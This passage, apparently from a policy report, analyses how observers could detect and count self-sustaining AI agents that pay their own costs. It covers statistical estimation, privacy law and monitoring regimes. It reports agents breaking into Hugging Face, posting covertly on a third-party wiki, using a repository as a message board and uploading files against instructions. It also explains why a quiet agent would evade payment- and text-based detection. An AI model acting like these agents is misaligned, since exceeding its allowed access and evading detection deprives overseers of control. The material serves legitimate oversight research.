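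Most investigators found the same core set of sites. Statisticians can use such overlaps to estimate how many sites everyone missed, but these searches all started from much the same names, phrases and questions, so they could all have missed a separate group of agents working on a different task. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there." Even for the agents that were found, Byrd told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the first report, so the true lag may be longer than 103 days.

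### OpenAI's response

Before the report came out, OpenAI told Reuters it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen. On 5 September, after confirming that the agents were its own, it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. On 9 September it said a wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. Leitner said the company had not contacted him.

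Accounts differ on why OpenAI kept quiet. Seetharaman and Satter cite four people who said that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so didn't belong in a report on it. Willison thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. However, it had been there for more than two months before anyone outside the company connected it to OpenAI.

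OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

| Track | Time until a public report |
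|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer |

Employees who disagree with their colleagues' decision not to disclose a case can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI also says it favours transparency when unsure how significant a case is, and that it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends.

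If someone had flagged the wiki posts on 21 June and the case had taken the 12-day track, OpenAI would have published a report in early July, about two months before the researchers did. But the wiki belonged to someone else, so the case would probably have taken the slowest track. Security and legal obligations can delay publication further. The framework is also voluntary, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI remains free to conceal incidents. European rules would not clearly have required a report either. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of their reporting categories cleanly.

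A disclosure deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the behaviour. OpenAI released six reports together with the framework. In one case, agents used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, they uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. The oldest incident in the reports dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI says the reports cover behaviour it observed in the previous six months. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October incident, although it was running the model itself.

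### Why Petrel would be harder to find

The wiki agents ran on computers that their developer controlled or paid for, so one company could both stop them all and confirm whose they were. If Petrel had copies on machines at a dozen cloud companies, no single company could do either.

The wiki agents also earned nothing, so their discovery is weak evidence of how well an observer could find agents from payments. The researchers recognised them by what they wrote. The agents identified themselves as agents, many put OpenAI in their names, and they left thousands of messages on a site where even one edit was unusual. Petrel has no reason to do any of this, and the public record of its sales contains no text to search.

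The case is also a poor basis for estimating recall, the share of such groups that get detected, because nobody knows how many other groups of agents were writing on public sites in the same months, and the one that was found was unusually conspicuous. It does show that four people without access to any company's private records could find a large group of agents, and that others could find more of its traces within hours.

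That second step could work on some self-sustaining agents, because they need customers and may have to advertise. If Petrel's copies each put up a web page offering shipping data, the pages would probably share whole sentences, so someone who found one could search for the others. The payment addresses on the pages would then lead to the copies' wallets. But as with matching cloud accounts, some pages might belong to strangers who had installed the same software.

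## Estimating how many agents there are and how fast they grow

Each record holder sees only some of the agents and mistakes other things for agents. An estimate of the number of agents has to correct for both errors. When agents are rare, false positives distort the estimate more than missed agents do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector examines 10 million automated wallets, of which 1,000 belong to self-sustaining agents, a base rate of 0.01%. The detector finds 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other wallets. That rate of wrong flags would be much lower than that of the Ethereum bot classifier described earlier, which wrongly flagged about 12% of people.

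| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other wallets | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

Only 900 of the 100,890 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.9%, so an investigator would have to check about 112 wallets to find one agent. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that found all 1,000 agents would still have a precision of only 1%. To reach 50% precision, a detector that found 900 agents could raise no more than 900 false alarms, or about one for every 11,000 other wallets.

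A base rate this low is realistic because so many ordinary agents are in use. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent Muse in a month and a half. Many of those accounts are probably idle. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that a little over 4 million people were using Muse each week some weeks after its launch. None of these agents has to pay its own running costs. If 1,000 self-sustaining agents were running alongside 4 million active Muse agents, even a perfect detector of AI agents would flag 4,000 ordinary agents for every self-sustaining one. The observer therefore needs evidence about who pays for an agent, as well as a way to tell language models from scripts.

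Combining two records improves precision a lot if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a cloud company checks the flagged wallets against its own accounts, also with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The wallets flagged in both records would include 810 agents and about 1,000 others, which raises precision to 45%. A third such record would raise it to 99%, but counting only the wallets flagged in all three would miss 271 of the 1,000 agents.

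In practice the errors would often be related. A small software firm that pays its bills in USDC looks like an agent in blockchain records, and may look like one to its cloud company too. If the cloud company wrongly flagged 20% of the wallets that the first detector had wrongly flagged, about 20,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 4%.

An observer who wants only a total could try to subtract the expected false alarms:

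agents = (alarms − f × wallets) / (r − f) = (100,890 − 100,000) / 0.89 = 1,000

This works only if the observer knows f almost exactly. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be 110,889 alarms, and the formula would give about 12,200 agents. It is safer to estimate the number of correct alarms from a random sample, as a model provider could do with its long-running customers. Dividing that number by recall would then account for agents the detector missed, but the observer would first have to measure recall, for instance by planting test agents.

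### Two incomplete lists

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch have marks. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen (1896) and Lincoln (1930), and notes that Lawrence and Giles used it in 1998 to estimate the size of the web from the overlaps between six search engines. For agents, lists from two record holders can replace the two catches.

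Suppose a cloud company lists 120 agents and a model provider lists 90, with 18 on both lists. The provider has then found 18 of the cloud company's 120, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all agents, its 90 must be 15% of the total, which makes 600:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 18 = 600

This formula tends to overestimate the population when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result, which gives 121 × 91 / 19 − 1, or about 579. The two lists contain 192 different agents, so about two thirds of the estimated population appears on neither list.

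*Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) gives a formula for the standard deviation:

σ = √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

Here it comes to about 106, so a 95% range around Chapman's figure runs from roughly 370 to 790.

*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) estimates population size using the chance that an individual appears on at least one list. If there are 600 agents, the cloud company has found 20% of them and the provider 15%. If the lists are independent, an agent's chance of being on at least one is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32%. Dividing the 192 distinct agents on the lists by 0.32 again gives 600.

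The range of 370 to 790 accounts only for chance, and it depends on four assumptions, all of which agents could easily violate. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, sets out these assumptions for estimates based on two lists.

| Assumption | How agents could violate it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | The provider tells the cloud company about some of its agents | Too low |
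| | The cloud company mostly lists agents that run their own models | Too high |
| Every agent is equally likely to be listed | Busy agents are conspicuous to both companies | Too low |
| The population stays the same | Some agents fail and new ones start between the two lists | Too high |
| The matches are correct | One agent appears under two names | Too high |
| | Two owners' copies of the same free software look like one agent | Too low |

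Dependence between the lists can make the estimate far too low without any sign of it in the data. Suppose there were really 1,000 agents. If the lists were independent, about 11 agents would be on both. But if the provider found 15% of the agents on the cloud company's list and 8% of the rest, 18 would be on both and the estimate would be 600. Two companies that look for similar signs of automation would probably produce lists like these, so if the matches are reliable, 600 is more likely to be too low than too high.

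Splitting the lists into groups of similar agents can reduce this error. The table divides the same counts of 120, 90 and 18 by how busy the agents are.

| | Cloud company | Model provider | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy agents | 80 | 45 | 15 | 240 |
| Quiet agents | 40 | 45 | 3 | 600 |

The total is now 840. The figure for quiet agents depends on only three matches; one more would lower it to 450, and one fewer would raise it to 900. With a third list, the observer could test for some kinds of dependence between the lists.

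Turnover could distort the estimate even more. If half the agents on the first list shut down before the second list was made and new ones replaced them, the formula would give twice the true number. Small sellers on x402 come and go much faster, since fewer than one in twenty of those active in July took any payments in August. Statisticians have models for populations with births and deaths, but these need repeated lists.

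Capture-recapture can't correct for agents that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as those that run their own model on stolen servers. It also can't remove false alarms. If both lists consisted mainly of small firms mistaken for agents, it would estimate the number of such firms, so the lists should contain only cases that someone has investigated.

### Rival counts of one botnet

Security researchers have had the same problem with botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of the Flashback botnet on a single day ranged from just over 500,000 to 1 million Macs. Later, one security company reported that infections had dropped to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000. Threatpost reports that the security company Arbor estimated that the Blaster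 worm of 2003 had infected 800,000 machines, while Microsoft estimated 8 million.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting network addresses. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues compared several counting methods on the part of the Mirai botnet within 38 networks in February 2018.

| Method | One day (average) | One week (average) | 28 days |
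|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses seen | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Addresses corrected for reassignment | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |
| Most addresses active at once | 1,700 | 1,972 | 2,335 |

The largest figure for the 28 days is sixteen times the smallest. The count of addresses grows with time because internet providers keep giving their customers new ones. Böck and colleagues therefore estimate how many addresses one machine would use. If an address lasts d days and the observer watches for T days, a machine appears under about (d + T)/d addresses. If addresses change daily, that is eight in a week, because the week usually starts and ends between changes.

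The researchers tested the methods on internet measurement devices whose true number they knew. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over a day and 5.12 times over 28 days. The largest number active at once was only 5% too low over 28 days. When the researchers simulated an observer who saw each device in 30% of hours, the largest number seen at once was a third of the true number, while the corrected count was still about nine-tenths of it.

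Counting wallets could overstate the number of agents, just as counting addresses can overstate the number of infected machines. If Petrel opened a new wallet every month, a year's count would show twelve agents instead of one. Correcting for this would be harder than correcting for changing addresses, because internet providers change addresses on fairly regular schedules, while an agent could switch wallets at any time. The correction can also fail when machines are infected only briefly. Seven machines infected for one day each can look like one machine that changes its address daily, and short-lived agents could be undercounted for the same reason.

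Researchers can inflate a count with their own software. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, reports that a typical day's records of the Storm botnet would suggest over 900,000 bots by identifier and over 300,000 by address, while the true number was probably below 40,000. Part of the excess came from other researchers and saboteurs, whose software posed as bots. *Storm*, by Enright, Voelker and colleagues, explains that a flaw in the real bots' software limited them to 32,767 possible identifiers, so the researchers could eventually recognize anything with a different identifier as an impostor. People who study AI agents also run many of them, and to keep these out of the count they would have to tell each other which wallets and accounts are theirs.

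Some errors also benefit the people who publish them. The EU's network security agency warned that botnet figures are unreliable partly because there is a strong incentive to exaggerate them, according to eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*.

### What counts as one agent

Some rival counts differ because they measure different things. *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (2007) distinguishes a botnet's footprint, all the machines it has ever infected, from its live population, the machines connected at the same time. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All* found botnets with footprints of over 100,000 machines but live populations that were usually a few thousand. The ERC-8004 registries keep entries for agents that have stopped running, so they record something like a footprint.

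A live count still requires a unit. The definition adopted earlier counts everything that spends from one pool of money as one agent, but three reasonable units can give different totals.

| Situation | Wallets | Running copies | Pools of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrel alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten copies share a wallet | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten copies each have a wallet and pay their own bills | 10 | 10 | 10 |
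| One copy spreads its money over ten wallets | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The pool of money is the right unit for deciding whether an agent sustains itself, because a copy that lives on another copy's earnings has no finances of its own. An observer can often recognise a pool because its wallets regularly top up any that runs low. A wallet that runs dry while the others have money to spare was probably not part of their pool.

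Counting pools is a poor way to notice replication, so the definition also requires a separate record of running copies. The unit also matters for capture-recapture. If a cloud company lists servers and a blockchain analyst lists wallets, ten servers might match one wallet, so the two have to convert their lists to a common unit before comparing them.

### What the agents' money could pay for

Money provides a rough check on any estimate, because a self-sustaining agent can't spend more than it earns for long. Hodge puts payments by apparent agents on x402, identified by their payment patterns, at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would rent roughly three to eight GPUs at $1,440 each per month, or support between 9 and 20 agents at Petrel's monthly costs of $525.60.

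These numbers are based on what agents spend on x402, not what they earn there, so they are not a ceiling on the agent population. Agents can also earn money from buyers that aren't agents. Petrel, for example, sells to brokers' programs, which TRM's tests would class as scripts. A safer ceiling uses all payments through the facilitators TRM knows, about $3.3 million a month. Even if every seller were an agent, that income would cover at most about 2,300 GPUs or 6,300 agents with Petrel's costs. If agents could run on $50 a month, the limit would rise to 66,000.

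The same arithmetic casts doubt on some larger claims. TFTC reports that Coinbase counted about 69,000 "active agents" on x402 around April 2026, and $50 million in payments since the protocol launched the previous May. That averages about $725 per agent over that whole period, enough to pay Petrel's bills for six weeks. Most of these agents must have had very low costs or someone else paying for them.

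Such a ceiling applies only to income that arrives through x402. It leaves out card payments, ordinary USDC transfers and money raised by selling tokens, such as the $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet. It also doesn't limit the number of agents running on stolen computing power, so even a million of them would be consistent with TRM's figures.

### How lag compares with accuracy

If a population doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to N is

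t = D × log₂(N / N₀)

Ten agents that double every five days reach 10,000 in about 50 days (5 × log₂(1,000)). The Anthropic study of household devices predicted a doubling time of days for agents that spread across them. Agents that have to find paying customers would probably grow more slowly.

At this rate, an estimate that is too low by half is only five days out of date. A slow report causes a much larger error, since the population would grow almost fiftyfold in the 28 days that OpenAI may have taken to learn of the posts on the German wiki. An observer who could find ten times as many of the agents would reach a given number of sightings about 17 days sooner. Publishing the count weekly instead of monthly could save up to 23 days and would probably be much cheaper.

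The definition of a self-sustaining agent also adds a lag, because it requires 30 days of solvency. The population doubles six times in 30 days, so only one agent in 64 is old enough to qualify. When there were 10,000 agents, the official count could include at most about 156. An observer who wants early warning should also publish the number of younger agents that have covered their costs so far.

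False alarms can delay the discovery of growth too. In the example with 10 million wallets, the total number of alarms would not double until there were about 114,000 agents, by which time the population would have doubled almost seven times from 1,000. But many of the false alarms would come from the same firms every month. An observer could investigate those firms once and then look only at newly flagged wallets, where growth would show up much sooner.

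### When better detection looks like growth

A detector can measure growth without finding every agent. If it always finds 10% of them, its count doubles whenever the population does. But if its recall, the share of agents it finds, changes, the count can change even when the population hasn't. For example, if there are 1,000 agents in both March and April, and an update raises recall from 20% to 40%, the count goes from 200 to 400.

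Adding new sources of data has the same effect. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) reports that traffic from AI and search crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, rose 48% across all of Cloudflare's customers between May 2024 and May 2025. Among a fixed set of customers, it rose only 18%, so much of the apparent growth came from websites that joined Cloudflare during that year.

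Growth estimates also depend on which months are compared. On the fixed set, traffic rose 32% from May 2024 to April 2025, then fell back. Hodge describes a similar rise and fall in the number of apparent agents paying through x402, which peaked in mid-2026. Someone with only two counts from the spring might have inferred steady exponential growth, while a longer series would have shown the decline.

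A fixed panel for agents would consist of the same cloud companies, websites and blockchains, examined with the same detection rules each time. When the rules have to change, the observer can apply both the old and new rules to the same month's records. If the old rules detect 200 agents in March and 220 in April, and the new rules detect 440 in April, the population grew by about 10%. Comparing the new April count with the old March count would wrongly give 120%. From May on, the observer can compare counts made under the new rules with the April count of 440.

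A fixed panel can also miss real growth. If new agents mostly rented machines from a marketplace that opened after the observer chose the panel, the count could stay flat while the population multiplied. The observer would need to add new sellers as they appear, but report them as a separate series until that series covers enough months to measure growth there too.

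## Privacy costs and legal limits

An observer looking for a thousand agents among ten million wallets has to examine the wallets of a great many people. Searching cloud accounts, model logs and website visits raises the same problem. Nearly everyone in these records has done nothing unusual, and some have good reasons to keep their affairs private.

### A person who looks like an agent

Inês is a hypothetical freelancer in Lisbon who turns doctors' letters into plain language. Patients upload a letter and pay fifty cents in USDC. Her program sends the letter to a language model and returns the result at any hour. Every morning it pays her server and model bills from the wallet that receives the patients' payments. She has a chronic illness and sometimes leaves the service unattended for weeks. But she sets the prices and chooses the suppliers herself, and the model only rewrites text, so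 she isn't running an agent.

If a person's wallet has many small receipts, regular payments for computing and no top-ups, a blockchain analyst would class it as a suspected agent. The person's cloud company could match the payments to a server that calls a model hundreds of times a day and that hardly anyone logs in to, which would make the wallet a probable case. In the earlier example of two independent checks on ten million wallets, more than half of the wallets flagged by both belonged to people or firms rather than agents.

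Each check exposes private information about Inês or her patients. Linking the wallet to her name reveals her whole payment history, perhaps including donations to a political party. The cloud company's flow records contain her patients' network addresses. The model provider could clear her by reading her API calls to see who makes the decisions, but those calls contain her patients' medical letters.

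If a company closed accounts automatically at the "probable" stage, she would lose her income the same day. If Circle also froze her wallet, she would lose access to her savings. Classifiers do make odd mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

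### Payment records in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find it. The amendment doesn't stop a company from examining its own records.

The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to payment records. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in 1976, people lose any legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to Bitcoin in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020). As the law firm Willkie (2020) describes the case, federal agents analysed public transactions and then sent the exchange Coinbase a subpoena, which needs no warrant. The records Coinbase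 provided helped them get a warrant to search Richard Gratkowski's home. The court found no protected privacy interest in either the blockchain data or Coinbase's records. Investigators could use the same method to identify the owner of a suspicious wallet.

The government can also request records on many people at once. According to Accounting Today's *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*, the IRS sought data on 500,000 Coinbase customers in 2016 and eventually received a subset. James Harper, one of those customers, sued, but an appeals court applied the third-party doctrine and rejected his claim (Baker McKenzie, *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses*, 2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

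The *Harper Petition* (2025) says over 14,000 customers were affected. It argues that the records revealed Harper's past transactions and also let the government follow his future ones, because anyone who knows who owns an address can watch it indefinitely, whereas a bank statement doesn't show later payments. The same argument would apply to any search for agents. It seems to describe the technology correctly, but it hasn't changed the law.

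### Conversations with a model

The Supreme Court has been more protective of phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of these records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to two hours of location data held by Google. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which covers data on every phone near a place at a given time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 phones, then more on nine of them, and finally three names. The Court compared the data to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them.

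UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. That claim may be too broad for payments, because the majority repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and bank records. The comparison with emails is more favorable to people who use language models, but before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal court decision on whether the amendment protects chatbot histories.

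The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when communications and cloud companies must disclose customer data and when they may do so voluntarily. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are "contents" of communications under the Act, so the government needs a warrant for them. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or equivalent for content, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas. Companies may not give customer records to the government without legal process, except in cases such as emergencies, but they may share non-content records with other companies.

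A search for agents would be harder to authorise than a search of one suspect's account, because nobody knows in advance which accounts to name. In 2025 investigators obtained a warrant for the OpenAI user who had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They knew the exact prompt and were looking for one person. A demand for every account whose prompts mention paying for its own server would select accounts by how they work, and it could easily include Inês. In 2024 an appeals court held that a geofence warrant was an unlawful general warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Chatrie* did not decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. Investigators would also struggle to show probable cause, since it isn't a crime for software to pay its own bills.

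These legal limits would apply even if an agent turned out to have no owner whose privacy needed protecting. In *Chatrie* the Court wrote, "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds." If Petrel's owner had really disappeared, perhaps nobody could complain about a search, but officials would know that only after looking.

Scanning by providers could also weaken users' claims to legal privilege. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, reports that a federal judge refused in February to treat a defendant's AI conversations about his legal exposure as privileged. It warns that courts may find confidentiality compromised if a provider reserves the right to retain or disclose what users type. Terms that let providers search for agents might therefore make it harder for ordinary users to keep their conversations out of court.

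### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies. Anyone who processes information about an identifiable person needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use no more data than that purpose requires. Payments by an ownerless agent might fall outside the GDPR, but Inês's payments don't. Since an analyst can't tell the two kinds of payment apart before investigating, it is safest to treat the whole dataset as personal data.

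The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports few changes from the 2025 draft. The board rejects the argument that a blockchain's technical design excuses its users from the GDPR. This creates a problem for public blockchains, because the GDPR gives people a right to have data erased in some circumstances and nobody can erase a confirmed payment.

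In its consultation report, EDPB (2026) dismissed complaints that the guidelines "ban public blockchains" as unrelated to the guidelines' substance. It does favour permissioned blockchains, which only approved participants can join, because they make it easier to allocate responsibilities. If businesses followed this advice, the operators of those blockchains would know their participants, but outside observers might no longer be able to read the payments.

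The GDPR also affects what an observer can publish. If an observer listed the addresses of suspected agents, as Bitquery did for its main x402 findings, the list would include Inês's wallet and could lead strangers to look into her finances. Publishing only the number of suspected wallets would protect her, but outsiders would have to trust the count.

If a company automatically closes the account of someone in the EU, that person can usually demand that a human review the decision, because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. An American would depend mostly on the company's terms of service.

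### Whether to look before there is a suspect

Civil-liberties groups object to general surveillance even when it has a good purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that without privacy, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. People who write or donate under a pseudonym would hold back for the same reason. They can't know that a search is only for agents, and a system that sorts wallets by their owners' sleeping hours and spending habits could find dissidents just as well.

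Surveillance tools also tend to spread once they exist. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn writes that they came to make up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the US. Google avoided them by moving location data onto users' devices, a year before the Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants.

People who live or work unusually are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. They may keep odd hours, automate their work because of a disability, or use stablecoins because they can't get a bank account. Many of them would also find it hard to appeal or to get by for a few weeks without income.

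Safety researchers can reply that the warrant system suits crimes that somebody has noticed. A population of solvent agents may give nobody a reason to complain until it is large, and by then the evidence may be gone. The German wiki had kept its records, but a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will no longer have those from the first month if suspicion arises in the third. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days to break in.

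Waiting could also harm privacy. If a large rogue population surprised governments, they would probably demand identity checks for everyone who rents a server, with little time to design them carefully. Model providers already scan traffic for other kinds of abuse, so an additional check might add little to users' current exposure.

How much privacy is lost depends largely on whether early warning requires reading what people write. Public pages and ordinary security alerts were enough to detect the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attack. This favours screening the less revealing records first and reading text only in the few cases that remain. But those agents were conspicuous. For a quiet agent like Petrel, text is the best available evidence that a model is in control, so a person or a machine would eventually have to read some of it.

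### Grouping conversations without reading them

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff who use the system for research see only the descriptions and totals. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so large-scale scanning is affordable.

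Clio assigned 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations to the right broad category in a test, but it is much less suitable for finding something new and small. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behaviour, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations.

According to the Clio paper, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The method can therefore reveal a small group of related accounts, but only without the protections that make the results safe to publish.

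Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers each studied about 250,000 conversations through such summaries. The data excluded API customers, so a program like Petrel could not have appeared in it. The researchers also had to word their questions carefully, because nobody could check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the model will give an answer for every conversation, even when there is little evidence for one. If someone asked how each customer's agent earns money, the results could easily include earnings for agents that have none.

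Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the published groups. In two weeks, the specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source tool by its distinctive wording. The same kind of clue would be useful to someone looking for copies of an agent. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make distinctive wording less likely to appear in the published groups. These changes will protect users better but make new agent software harder to spot.

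Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) question in *CLIOPATRA* whether the existing protections are enough. Using artificial target conversations on a local copy of Clio, they showed that an attacker who could add conversations to the data and already knew a few facts about a person could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but very impractical, partly because it announces the sampling period only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit didn't test for this attack, and that only formal guarantees would be enough.

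### Noisy counts and private matching

Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee by adding random noise to published numbers. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one account, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the published result is almost equally likely whether or not Inês's account is in the data, so it reveals very little about her. For a simple count, the publisher can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise is then smaller than about 3/ε in 95% of cases.

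Each new count reveals a little more, and under the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. If a company allows a total ε of 1 for the year and publishes monthly, each count gets an ε of 1/12 and is usually within 36 of the true number. Publishing weekly widens that margin to 156, so a population has to double about two more times to stand out. That takes two months if the population doubles monthly, which is longer than the time saved by publishing weekly, but only 11 days if it doubles every five days.

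Private set intersection lets two companies compare customer lists without showing them to each other. Exchanging hashes would not protect wallet addresses, because anyone can hash all the addresses on a public blockchain and look for matches. In one common method, each company scrambles its own entries with a secret number. They exchange the results, and each scrambles the other's entries with its own number. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same value, while the rest look random.

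A variant reveals only the number of matches. The cloud company and model provider in the capture-recapture example could learn that 18 agents were on both of their lists of suspects, and estimate the population from that, without naming a customer. However, an agent that pays one company by card and the other from a wallet would not match. The method also can't find agents that neither company already suspects.

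The table compares how many agents must exist before each method can detect them, in a population that starts at ten and doubles monthly. It assumes that copies of an agent form a single group and that there are no false alarms. For matching, one company finds 20% of agents and the other independently finds 15%. The other methods recognise every agent they examine.

| Method | Agents needed | Months from ten agents |
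|---|---|---|
| Grouping for safety, with no minimum size | 2 | Already visible |
| Private matching of two companies' lists | 33, for one expected match | 1.7 |
| Monthly count with differential privacy | 36 | 1.8 |
| Groups of at least 50 accounts, all accounts examined | 50 | 2.3 |
| Weekly count with differential privacy | 156 | 4.0 |
| Groups of at least 50 accounts, 1 in 400 accounts sampled | 20,000 | 11.0 |

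Sampling combined with a minimum group size delays detection of a new population the longest. Differential privacy adds comparatively little error, since false alarms would probably distort the count by far more than 36. But it limits only what the published count reveals. The company must still classify Inês's account to produce that count, and its staff could act on a misclassification.

### Proving that a visitor is human

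Personhood credentials let people prove they are human without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a credential that the applicant keeps on a phone. When a website requires proof of personhood, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone can also create a different pseudonym for each site, so a site can limit each person to one account without being able to link that person's accounts across sites.

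Such credentials could make small numbers of agents much easier to detect. In the earlier example of a website with 100 agents among 10,000 daily visitors, only about half of the detector's alarms were correct. If the other 9,900 visitors were all people and 90% of them showed a credential, the detector would assess only the remaining 990 people and the 100 agents. It would raise about ten false alarms instead of 99, and 91% of its alarms would be correct.

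This improvement would harm the 990, who might lack identity documents, distrust the issuer or prefer not to take part. Each would be no more likely than before to set off an alarm, but the site's operators would have more reason to trust the alarm and less reason to consider an appeal. If sites required a credential to post at all, people who fear their government might stop writing, since a mathematical guarantee doesn't help someone who is afraid to apply for the credential.

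A credential, like an identity check at a cloud company, doesn't show who is acting now. Inês could use hers to prove she exists, but not that she makes the decisions in her business. She would still need a reviewer willing to talk to her and look at her supplier contracts instead of opening her patients' letters.

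## What a monitoring regime would need

If Petrel's owner disappeared, its cloud company, its model provider and the vendor that sells it ship positions would each have part of the evidence. None of them would have to report it, and no office collects such reports. Governments have built many of the necessary systems for other purposes, such as catching money launderers and controlling chip exports. A regime for agents would have to settle which companies report, what triggers a report, what it contains, who combines the reports, what anyone may do in response, and how someone like Inês can object.

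### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Company | Nearest existing duty | Why it misses Petrel |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds and GPU companies | US export controls on computing for Chinese customers | Petrel rents one small server |
| Model providers | Incident reports under Californian and EU rules | Petrel has harmed nobody |
| Crypto exchanges | Suspicious-activity reports; the travel rule | Petrel doesn't use an exchange |
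| Stablecoin issuers | Money-laundering rules and lawful orders to freeze tokens | No order names Petrel's wallet |
| x402 facilitators | Unsettled; it depends on whether they count as handling customers' money | They only post payments that others have signed |
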